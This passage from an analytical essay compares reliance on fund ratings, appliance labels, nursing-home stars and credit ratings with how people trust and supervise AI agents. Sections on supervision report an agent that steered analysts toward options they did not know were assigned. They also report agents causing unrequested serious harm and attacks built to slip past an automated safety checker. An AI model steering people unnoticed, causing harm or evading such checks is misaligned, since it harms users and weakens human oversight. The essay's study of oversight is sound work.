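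Investors mostly ignored the more precise figures. Having two, three or four globes made no detectable difference, although those three grades covered the middle 80 percent of funds. Yet a fund that just missed five globes took in less money each month than a nearly identical fund that just got them, by about 0.6 percent of its assets. For a fund that just missed two globes, the shortfall was about 0.4 percent. Funds in the worst three percentiles had larger outflows than other one-globe funds, so some investors apparently did look at the more precise figures.

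The globes did not predict higher returns. Five-globe funds earned less than one-globe funds on every measure Hartzmark and Sussman tried, by between 0.16 and 0.56 percentage points a month. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance, and 11 months is a short record. Buyers who wanted to support responsible businesses may not have minded, but those hoping for better returns had little reason to choose five-globe funds.

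### The ENERGY STAR label

Every new refrigerator sold in the United States must carry a yellow EnergyGuide label showing the model's annual electricity use and estimated running cost. Efficient models can also carry the ENERGY STAR label, which shows only that a model met a threshold for its type. The running cost on the yellow label is more informative, but it assumes a national average electricity price, so a careful buyer also has to look up the local price.

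Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, studied refrigerator purchases at a large American retailer from 2008 to 2011. In April 2008 the government tightened the ENERGY STAR requirement for refrigerators from at least 15 percent less electricity than the federal limit to at least 20 percent less, and 674 of the retailer's 1,483 models lost the label. This let Houde compare demand for the same refrigerator in the same store with and without the label. Houde also used differences in local electricity prices to measure how much buyers responded to running costs.

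Houde then fitted a statistical model that divides buyers into three types. The last column of the table shows how much label followers would pay for certification on top of the expected electricity savings.

| Household income | Considered running costs | Followed the label | Used neither | Extra value placed on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
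| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

These sums are large compared with the electricity savings. In 2010 the average certified refrigerator in Houde's data used 24 fewer kilowatt-hours a year than the average uncertified one. At the average electricity price, this saved about $2.70 a year, or $49 over 18 years.

Houde's simulation suggests that buyers would be about $5 to $12 better off without the label, partly because more of them would work out running costs. This comes closer than the fund studies to showing that a summary replaces better information, but the evidence is indirect. The label existed throughout the period, so Houde could not observe whether more buyers would work out running costs without it, and instead proves that they would in the model. The simulation also leaves out the time and effort the label saves, which could easily be worth more than $5 to someone buying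 a refrigerator.

### Stars for nursing homes

People who had made little use of detailed information about American nursing homes seem to have used a summary of it. For years, the government website Nursing Home Compare had published separate measures such as staffing levels, violations found by inspectors, and the share of residents with pressure ulcers. In December 2008 it added an overall rating of one to five stars. The government ranked homes within each state by their inspection results, then added or subtracted stars for especially good or bad staffing and clinical measures. The separate measures remained on the site, but less prominently.

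Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*, compared nursing homes just above and just below the cutoff for each star rating. The homes could not have aimed to land just above a cutoff, because the government had not yet published its formula. In the first six months, homes that got four stars instead of three, or five instead of four, gained admissions. Getting two stars instead of one made no difference to admissions. The gains were larger for homes with free beds and in places with more competition.

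Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, compared families' choices before and after the stars appeared. One-star homes typically lost 8 percent of their market share, and five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. Every home in the country got its stars at the same time, so there was no unrated group for comparison, and other changes in those years may explain part of the shift. The one-star result is compatible with Perraillon and colleagues' finding if families avoided one-star and two-star homes about equally.

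Perraillon and colleagues review earlier research that found the separate measures had little or no effect on which nursing home people chose. The stars therefore had little to replace, and may well have led some families to better homes. Similarly, a manager who would never have opened an agent's audit report loses nothing by reading the certificate instead. The risk is greater for a manager who would otherwise have read the report.

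### Why buyers follow the summary

Counting a fund's stars is much easier than judging whether its manager is skilled. People often answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing, which psychologists call substitution. A company manager who wonders whether an AI agent will pay the right refunds might see that it has a certificate and feel that she has her answer.

Substitution could explain investors' indifference to the change in Morningstar's method, but Ben-David and colleagues think that investors treat the stars as advice from a trusted expert and let the expert decide what to measure. The two explanations call for different remedies. A manager who had confused two questions might only need a reminder of what the score covers, while one who had knowingly deferred to the issuer would need a reason to doubt the issuer's judgment.

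There is better evidence that buyers react to the boundaries between categories. The globes and the nursing home stars both changed people's choices at cutoffs where the products on either side were almost the same. The cause need not be in the buyer's head, though. Some of Morningstar's clients could filter their searches by globes, and a search for five-globe funds leaves out a four-globe fund however close it came. A purchasing system that lists only agents scoring 80 or more would likewise hide one that scored 79, even if every manager using it knew that one point meant nothing. (A later section covers organizations that write such cutoffs into their rules, as many do with credit ratings.)

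Preferring a product just above a cutoff to one just below it does little harm when the two are nearly identical. Ignoring large differences between products with the same rating can do more harm, for example when a buyer gives an agent that scored 81 the same access as one that scored 99 because both got an A.

#### The halo effect

Buyers may also assume that a product with one good quality has others. To test whether this explained the popularity of five-globe funds, Hartzmark and Sussman randomly assigned one, three or five globes to three funds and asked 269 business students and 576 online participants to judge them. The table shows how participants rated a five-globe fund compared with a one-globe fund.

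| Rating on a seven-point scale | Business students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | 0.4 higher | 0.8 higher |
| Expected risk | 0.6 lower | 0.8 lower |

Investors usually have to accept more risk to get higher returns, so expecting both higher returns and lower risk suggests a general good feeling about the fund rather than a calculation. The business students, who presumably knew more about finance than the online participants, gave somewhat less extreme answers but followed the same pattern.

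The halo effect explains only part of the students' preference for five-globe funds. When they divided $1,000 between a fund and a savings account, they put $108 more into a five-globe fund than into a one-globe fund. After Hartzmark and Sussman controlled for the risk and performance the students expected from each fund, a $48 difference remained. Some students seem to have valued sustainability for its own sake.

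The high value that some buyers placed on the ENERGY STAR label is ambiguous for the same reason. They may have thought that certified refrigerators were better made, which would be a halo effect, or they may just have enjoyed buying something good for the environment. A manager is unlikely to get much pleasure from owning a certified agent, but she might pay extra for one because the certificate would protect her from blame if the agent went wrong. So a high price for certified agents would not prove that buyers overestimate them.

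### When following a summary is sensible

Buyers may follow a summary because studying the details isn't worth their time. Houde's model assumes that buyers weigh the effort of learning about energy costs against what they stand to gain, and some of the results fit this assumption. Buyers were more likely to consider running costs where those costs were high, and less likely to consider them where refrigerator prices varied widely, which made the price more worth their attention.

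Houde estimates that full information about running costs would have been worth only $13 to $23, depending on income, to buyers who ignored energy altogether. If looking up electricity prices and doing the arithmetic would have taken an hour, a buyer could reasonably decide not to bother.

For buyers who followed the label, full information would have been worth $28 in the lowest income group and $70 in the highest. They had more to gain from it than buyers who ignored energy did, so following the label had left them worse off than ignoring energy would have. This is a clear sign of relying too much on a summary, but it depends on treating the extra value they placed on the label as a mistake. If Houde leaves that extra value out of the calculation, following the label works about as well as ignoring energy.

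Limited attention is a weaker excuse for ignoring information that takes no effort to find. Investors could read a fund's percentile rank right next to its globes. A manager can read a breakdown on the same page as an agent's overall score in a few seconds, while a 40-page audit report may take an afternoon. The manager therefore has less excuse for overlooking a very low privacy score in the breakdown than for leaving the report unread.

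A summary score can also be sensible for each buyer to follow and still cause problems when many buyers follow it. In *Non-Fundamental Demand and Style Returns* (2020), Ben-David and colleagues found that investors chasing high Morningstar star ratings strongly affected the returns of whole groups of similar stocks. If hundreds of companies chose the same agent because it had the top score, a flaw that the score missed would affect all of them at once.

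#### Would companies do better?

Companies have more money at stake than a family buying a refrigerator, and can pay someone to read the details. The best evidence on whether this makes them rely less on ratings comes from the globes. Some funds offer a separate share class for institutions, usually with a minimum investment of more than $100,000. The monthly gap between one-globe and five-globe funds was 0.72 percent of assets in these classes and about 0.60 percent in the others, so large investors do not seem to have responded any less to the globes. However, the institutional classes also include some employees' retirement accounts, so this comparison cannot show how professional buyers alone behaved.

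The evidence on ratings of funds, refrigerators and nursing homes is also more relevant to choosing an agent than to supervising one. Unlike an investor, who can't approve each of a fund's trades, a company can approve each refund an agent issues. A manager who chose an agent for its score alone could still correct the mistake by checking its work carefully at first.

Researchers could test whether scores affect that checking by copying the study of Morningstar's change of method. Some companies may run agents on models whose grades changed only because the Cloud Security Alliance revised its formula. Researchers could use those companies' records to see whether they then checked more or less of the agents' work. A company that checked less after its model's grade rose, even though the agent's error rate had not fallen, would probably be relying too much on the grade, unless the new formula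 measured something relevant to its work that the old one missed.

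## Supervising a system one has been told is reliable

After a manager buys an agent, someone has to supervise it every day and notice its errors, usually alongside other work. If the agent is reliable, nearly everything the supervisor checks will be correct. A high trust score could make her check less, but so could months of seeing the agent produce correct work. A company whose staff have stopped checking therefore can't assume that the score is the cause.

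Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision for decades, often with simulated aircraft controls and military equipment. A few experiments varied what participants were told about the equipment's reliability, which comes close to giving some supervisors a trust score and others none.

### What operators expect and what they hear

People may expect automation to perform well even when nobody gives them a reliability figure. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable.

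A score might help a supervisor in that position by reminding her that a good agent still makes some mistakes. But Dzindolet and colleagues also found that when they explained to students why the aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it and relied on it more, whether or not it deserved their trust. A vendor that explains why its agent misreads handwritten receipts gives the supervisor a useful warning about those receipts, but may also make her more forgiving of the agent's other errors.

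The best evidence that an accurate figure improves reliance comes from *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands. Their experiment simulates a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. The device sends a signal to a target, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown," and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken transponder. How strongly a soldier should take "unknown" as a sign of an enemy depends on how often such targets turn out to be hostile.

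Wang and colleagues had 24 people identify targets in a simulation, with and without the aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told half the participants what it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid changed each person's readiness to call a target hostile. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted to it more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves.

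This figure was accurate and specific to the device and task in the study. An agent's overall score is usually much less specific. For the refund supervisor, a comparable figure would be the share of refunds marked "uncertain" that are wrong, measured on her own company's orders.

Even then, she might know the figure without acting on it. In the same experiment, people who trusted the aid's reports more tended to rely on them more, and also tended to believe that the aid was more reliable. But their beliefs about its reliability were not correlated with how much they relied on it. (With only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest correlation.)

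In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) had participants do two tasks at once with help from automation that was right 75 percent of the time. They told some participants the true figure and told others it was 60 or 90 percent. One experiment lasted two days and another lasted four.

At first, people expected the automation to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, those told 90 percent no longer overestimated its reliability, while those told 60 percent underestimated it for the rest of both experiments. The groups used the automation in much the same way, and their use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

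These findings suggest that an inflated score does less lasting damage than critics fear, and that a score that is too low may be harder to correct. They also fit the speed-dating experiments, in which a model's stated accuracy had less effect once people had seen its results. However, people can soon notice an inflated claim when the automation is wrong a quarter of the time, because it has only a 0.3 percent chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. Someone supervising an agent that fails once in 200 jobs has far fewer chances to notice that its score is inflated.

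### Complacency

Supervisors may also miss errors because they have stopped looking for them. Researchers call this complacency, although the main cause seems to be competing demands on people's attention rather than laziness.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated the problem in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system handled a constant share of the faults for some participants, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent, and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

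After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability had become much worse at catching the faults it missed. They caught about 33 percent, compared with about 82 percent for people whose automation varied in reliability. Average reliability was about the same for both groups, so the difference came from whether reliability stayed constant. Perhaps people who had seen the automation get worse kept watching in case it happened again.

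In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They were very efficient at catching faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Companies can change a supervisor's other duties more easily than her character. Someone who spends an hour a day only reviewing refunds may catch more errors than someone who reviews them between phone calls.

The review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The review also covers automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Training and instructions don't reliably prevent this bias either. If the same is true of people supervising AI agents, a company can't solve the problem just by reminding staff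 that a certificate is no guarantee.

Parasuraman and Manzey describe how success can make complacency worse. A busy supervisor might approve ten refunds without opening them, then twenty the next day. Each time nothing goes wrong, checking seems less necessary. This can happen without a trust score, though a high score might make it happen in the first week instead of the third month. The experiment on bacterial infestation offers some support for this, since its certificate lowered vigilance before people used the system but had no direct effect afterwards.

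A drop in checking is not enough to show complacency, because checking less can also be the right response to success. Suppose a refund agent fails once in 200 jobs, and a check costs $3 and catches every failure. A supervisor who stops checking $20 refunds saves her company money, while one who stops checking $2,000 refunds costs it an average of $7 a job. Both may have seen the same run of successes, from which they can infer that failures are rare but not how expensive the next one will be.

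### When experience can correct a score

If an agent fails once in 200 runs, a supervisor who reviews 50 runs and would recognize any failure has a 78 percent chance of seeing none. A clean record of 50 runs also doesn't prove that the failure rate is this low, because an agent that fails four times as often, on 2 percent of runs, still has a 36 percent chance of producing the same record. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of one in 200, the supervisor would have to review about 600 runs.

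Failures can tell a supervisor a lot about an agent, but how much they change her estimate of its failure rate depends on how much weight she gives its trust score. Suppose she takes a score of 99 to mean that the agent fails 1 percent of the time, then reviews 50 runs and finds five failures. She can combine the two by treating the score as a record of earlier runs. If she treats it as worth 1,000 runs, it counts as ten failures in 1,000. Adding her five in 50 makes 15 in 1,050, so her estimate rises from 1 percent to only 1.4 percent. If she treats it as worth ten runs, her estimate rises to 8.5 percent.

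| Weight given to the score | Estimated failure rate after no failures in 50 | Estimated failure rate after five failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 past runs | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| 100 past runs | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 past runs | 1.0% | 1.4% |

If a failure costs $100 and a check costs $3, a supervisor should check every job once the failure rate is above 3 percent. If she gives the score more weight than 175 past runs, she will still estimate a rate below 3 percent after five failures and leave the agent unchecked.

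The vendor ran at least 1,000 tests, but giving them a weight of 1,000 is reasonable only if they resemble her own jobs. If they don't, her own 50 runs may be more informative.

The five failures are a strong sign that the score doesn't apply to her jobs. An agent with a 1 percent failure rate would fail five or more times in only about one of every 7,000 batches of 50 runs. Suppose the supervisor starts out 95 percent sure that the failure rate on her jobs is 1 percent, but allows a 5 percent chance that it is 10 percent. After five failures in 50 runs, she should be about 99 percent sure that it is 10 percent. She can start out confident in the score and still correct her estimate quickly, provided she has allowed for the possibility that the score describes different work.

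All of this assumes that she recognizes failures and treats all failures of the same kind alike, and people don't necessarily do either. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested how trust depends on when an error occurs and how serious it is. The 364 participants played military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images, with either no mistakes or one, in which it flagged something harmless as dangerous.

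Everyone who saw a mistake saw a system that was right 13 times out of 14, but they didn't trust it equally. Average trust was 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. When Freel and colleagues compared individual groups, they found significant differences only in the military scenario.

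Trusting a system less after a serious error is reasonable, because the severity of errors matters as well as their number. Giving more weight to a recent error is harder to justify, unless it suggests that the system has changed, perhaps after an update. Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so some of the effect might have worn off by the next day. Still, a supervisor who found a $2,000 mistake yesterday may check more of an agent's work than one who found the same mistake months ago, even if their agents have identical records.

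Freel and colleagues varied the errors but not what people heard about the system's accuracy, and they measured trust rather than reliance. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a high score would have protected trust after a serious late error, as critics might fear, or made the disappointment worse.

### How people supervise AI agents

The newer studies of people working with agents did not test trust scores either, but they suggest a baseline for how much checking declines when people have only their own experience, the agent's reputation and the software's settings to guide them.

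Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of their sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions.

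Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

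That is probably part of the explanation, but not every interruption means the user caught an error. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. The figures don't show how many errors either group missed.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more. People who found they couldn't trust the agent may have given up long before reaching 750 sessions, so the rise in automatic approval could partly reflect who stayed.

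Some of the extra freedom was probably justified, because supervisors should intervene less as a system improves. Among Anthropic's own employees, the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But software is easier to check than most work, as Anthropic points out, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. The supervisor of a refund agent has no similar way to test whether a customer is telling the truth.

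#### Work that is hard to check

An agent can also produce work that its user isn't able to evaluate. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals with different levels of skill in data science. All used the same agent on a hiring test from a large American company and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less but more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

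A manager who measured only how much got done would have preferred the people who checked least. The study had 20 participants, too few to show how common this is, but it suggests that expertise protects people partly by making them willing to work more slowly. Companies that buy an agent because they lack experts won't have that protection.

Experts may still let an agent make many of their decisions. In a randomized trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy using data and an AI coding agent. The analysts had to make four analytical choices, each between two defensible options, and then recommend whether to continue the policy. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favor for each choice. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

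Participants chose the option the agent favored 86 percent of the time across four analytical choices, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Even after taking a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favored the other option. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, people often kept their first answer when the model disagreed. That model gave only a prediction, while the agent gave reasons and worked on the analysis with participants.

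The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the analysts' recommendations by about 17 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. A supervisor who reviews only an agent's final proposal may therefore step in after the important decisions have been made.

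Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the trial shows deference rather than over-reliance. It also shows that people have trouble seeing their own deference, so a company can't find out how much its staff rely on an agent just by asking them. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

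#### Testing supervisors with planted errors

Approval records don't show how carefully users review an agent's requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. They may hardly read them, or about 97 percent of the requests may be harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they don't agree to everything. They may pay more attention to plans because plans are rarer and matter more, or they may find more to disagree with in them.

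To find out how well people review such requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

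The decline looks a lot like complacency. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so the people who got through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated alternative to manual approval. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that real supervisors could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

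A supervisor who missed that many errors would find it very hard to learn from experience that a score was wrong. Suppose the refund agent with a score of 99 fails in five runs out of 50, and its supervisor reviews all 50 but has only a 13.6 percent chance of noticing each failure. She has a 48 percent chance of noticing none of them. On average she will notice 0.7 failures, or about 1.4 percent of runs, which is close to the 1 percent the score implies. Her experience would therefore seem to confirm the score, even though the agent actually fails in 10 percent of runs.

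A company can find out whether its supervisors over-rely on an agent by planting a few errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the supervisors catch. To test the effect of a score, it could tell a randomly chosen half of them that the agent scored 99 and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

Many Claude Code users had already stopped reviewing each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off, and 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated checker reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The checker blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

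Combining the two would have added little, because the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the checker allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

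The checker now has a published catch rate, and users may rely on it as they would on a trust score. That rate comes from one set of planted commands. In a separate test with attacks designed to get past the checker, it missed 7 percent even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These changes would be a small share of the agent's actions, so people might review them as carefully as they review plans. They might also review them badly after months of leaving everything else to the checker. Anthropic's figures don't show which is more likely.

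## How organizations turn a score into a rule

A supervisor who sees an agent make mistakes can start checking more of its work, whatever its score. In a company, though, someone else often decides how much she checks. A risk committee might read that an agent scored 84 and adopt a policy that agents scoring above 80 can pay refunds without human approval. An engineer then changes the software's settings, and the agent's refunds stop appearing in the supervisor's queue. She may still distrust the agent, but she can no longer review its refunds before they are paid.

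A score can therefore make an organization rely more on an agent without changing the supervisor's opinion of it. The organization also takes longer to learn from experience that it relies on the agent too much. In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy figure lost most of its influence once people saw the model's results, but a committee that meets every three months may see no results between meetings. If the agent handles 500 refunds a week and gets 6 percent wrong, it will make about 390 errors before the committee meets again.

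Rules can also prevent over-reliance. If the software requires a person to approve every refund above $500, whatever the agent's score, a busy supervisor can't waive the approval. Supervisors tend to check less after months of good results, so a sensible rule may work better than letting each of them decide when to check.

### Blame, budgets and other pressures

A recognized rating gives the person who relied on it a defense if things go wrong. Suppose a manager tests two agents and expects errors to cost her company $50,000 a year with the first and $30,000 with the second. Only the first has a well-known certificate. If it fails badly, she can say that independent auditors had approved it, but if the second fails, she will have to explain why she bought an agent without a certificate. She may therefore choose the first, and her company would then rely on the worse agent even though her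 trust in both is well calibrated.

Budgets can have a similar effect. If the manager's department pays for checks and another department covers the losses from bad refunds, a rule that ends checking saves her department money even when the company loses more than it saves.

Companies also have protections that individuals lack. They can pay specialists to read an audit report and spread the cost over thousands of jobs. They can also run a pilot in which staff review everything. At $3 a check, a company with 500 refunds a week could review all of them for four weeks for $6,000. If the reviewers caught every error, they would find about 10 errors with an agent that fails once in 200 jobs and about 40 with one that fails once in 50. A supervisor who has seen only 50 jobs often can't tell those two agents apart. Internal auditors can repeat the pilot after the agent is updated.

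Liability can either reduce over-reliance on scores or increase it. A company owes its customer the correct refund whatever grade its agent had, so it has a good reason to prevent errors. But if a court, regulator or boss accepts a certificate as proof of reasonable care, employees have a reason to collect certificates instead of checking the agent's work.

Financial firms have used credit ratings for decades, and they have many specialists, auditors and lawyers. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether such experts keep an organization from relying too much on a summary.

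### How credit ratings became binding

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade bonds from AAA down by how likely the borrower is to repay. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade.

Investors are usually free to disagree with a rating, but American insurers are less free to do so because regulators use ratings to determine how much capital (owners' money available to absorb losses) an insurer needs. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the capital charges that applied to life insurers' bonds until a 2021 reform.

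| Rating | Capital charge per $100 of bonds |
|---|---|
| AAA to A− | $0.39 |
| BBB+ to BBB− | $1.26 |
| BB+ to BB− | $4.46 |
| B+ to B− | $9.70 |
| CCC+ to CCC− | $22.31 |
| CC and below | $30.00 |

An insurer's charge for a BB+ bond would be three and a half times as high as for a BBB− bond, even if its analysts were certain that the BB+ bond was safer than most BBB− bonds. For an insurer with $1 billion of BBB− bonds, a downgrade to BB+ would raise the charge from $12.6 million to $44.6 million. Some regulations went further and prohibited insurers from holding speculative-grade bonds.

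### Choosing the riskiest bonds that qualify

Under these rules, an insurer needed no more capital for an A− bond than for an AAA bond. In *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, Becker and Ivashina (2012) examined whether insurers took advantage of such gaps in the rules. They compared insurers' bond holdings between 2004 and 2010 with those of pension funds and mutual funds, which did not face these capital requirements.

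Insurers preferred bonds in the safer categories, as the regulators intended. Within the investment-grade categories, however, they preferred bonds with high yields. Of the investment-grade bonds held by the three kinds of investor before the financial crisis, insurers owned 63 percent of the lowest-yielding quarter and 86 percent of the highest-yielding quarter.

When a bond yields more than others with the same rating, investors usually consider it riskier, and they are often right. Becker and Ivashina also measured risk by the price of insuring a bond against default. Within the top category, bonds in the riskiest-looking quarter had a 6 percent chance of falling into a lower category in the next three months, compared with 1 percent for those in the safest-looking quarter.

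The high-yielding bonds that insurers preferred did not outperform others, and their prices fluctuated more, which suggests that insurers did not choose them through skill at spotting bargains. The preference was also stronger among insurers that were short of capital, and among publicly traded insurers with weaker corporate governance, although the data included few of those. The insurers with the strongest preference lost more of their stock-market value in 2008.

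The regulators relied on the ratings, but these insurers do not seem to have put too much faith in them. The insurers could see which bonds the market considered risky, and they bought those bonds because the rule ignored the difference in risk.

Departments in a company could treat a cutoff of 80 the same way. Suppose two refund agents qualify. One asks a person about unusual claims, while the other pays them immediately and costs less to run. If the score doesn't measure this difference, a department with a long queue has a good reason to choose the second agent. The department will probably know what the score leaves out because it works with the agents every day, but the committee that set the cutoff may not.

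### Selling because the grade fell

A rule with a cutoff can also force many organizations to do the same thing at once. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, studied 1,179 bonds that rating agencies downgraded from investment grade to speculative grade between 2001 and 2005. Insurers owned about a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, so when a bond lost its investment grade, many of its owners had a reason to sell, and other insurers had the same reason not to buy.

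Insurers with less capital to spare were more likely to sell right away. Adjusted for wider market movements, the median price fell by more than 11 percent in the first three weeks, but most of that loss had disappeared by the sixteenth week. The median fall over five weeks was more than 14 percent for bonds owned mainly by the most constrained insurers, compared with less than 8 percent for bonds owned by insurers with capital to spare.

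A downgrade is bad news, so some fall in price would be reasonable even without forced selling. The recovery is better evidence that prices fell too far. Ellul and colleagues found no comparable fall and recovery in bonds that agencies downgraded only as far as BBB−, the lowest investment grade, or after very large sales unrelated to ratings. In a later version of the paper, they add that the effects appeared larger when insurers were in financial trouble and other buyers were short of money.

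The sales were fairly small compared with what insurers owned, but some insurers sold bonds at prices that were temporarily too low, and other investors profited by buying them.

An agent's grade could cause a similar rush. Suppose a company requires human approval when its agent scores below 80, and an update lowers the score from 81 to 79. The agent may be hardly any worse, but the company now has to review all 10,000 refunds it processes each month. At five minutes each, that takes 833 hours a month, or about five full-time reviewers. If the company has kept only two, it will have to delay refunds, find another agent or ignore its own rule. Other companies that use the same agent and cutoff would be looking for reviewers and replacement agents in the same week.

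### Did investors look past the rating?

Mortgage-backed securities, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, were much harder to understand than corporate bonds. Their issuers pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. The safest tranches had first claim on the money and usually got a AAA rating.

In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) studied securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Ratings were closely related to prices even after the researchers controlled for many characteristics of the securities and loans. But the part of the ratings that those characteristics didn't explain was much less useful for predicting defaults. Prices therefore seem to have depended on ratings more than the information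 in the ratings justified. The evidence was preliminary, but it comes closer to showing over-reliance than evidence that investors merely responded to ratings, because the researchers also tested how well ratings predicted defaults.

Credit ratings on mortgage-backed securities contained useful information. In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) found that rating agencies gave high ratings to a smaller share of a deal when its mortgages were riskier. However, the agencies' standards declined between early 2005 and mid-2007. An investor who had learned from earlier deals how far to trust an AAA rating would have trusted later AAA ratings too much.

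Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, tested whether investors relied only on ratings. Overall, differences in yield between securities with the same rating predicted which ones would do worse, which would not have happened if investors had relied only on ratings. After allowing for ratings, securities at the 75th percentile of yields were 23 to 33 percent more likely to default than those at the 25th. Below AA, when yields and ratings ranked the risk of two securities differently, yields better predicted future downgrades.

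AAA securities were the exception. Their yields did not predict their performance to a statistically significant degree, although the housing crash produced large differences among them. Adelino suggests that less informed investors bought the AAA securities, or that the same investors researched them less. Many of the buyers were either government-sponsored agencies, such as Fannie Mae, or investment vehicles set up by banks. AAA securities had the lowest capital requirements if a bank had to bring them back onto its own books, which gave banks a reason other than quality to want them. More specialized investors bought the lower-rated tranches.

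Another study, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011), found more skepticism about AAA ratings when it compared tranches from large and small issuers. Issuers pay for their own ratings, so an agency had more to lose by disappointing a large one. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded a yield premium over a safe benchmark that was about 10 percent larger on large issuers' tranches than on similarly rated tranches from small issuers, even when the tranches were rated AAA. Their suspicion was justified, because the prices of the large issuers' tranches later fell about 10 percent more.

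Investors earned only about 0.15 percentage points more in yield for taking that risk, or $1,500 a year on a $1 million investment. The finding is also compatible with Adelino's, because an investor can suspect that large issuers get generous ratings without studying the loans behind any particular security.

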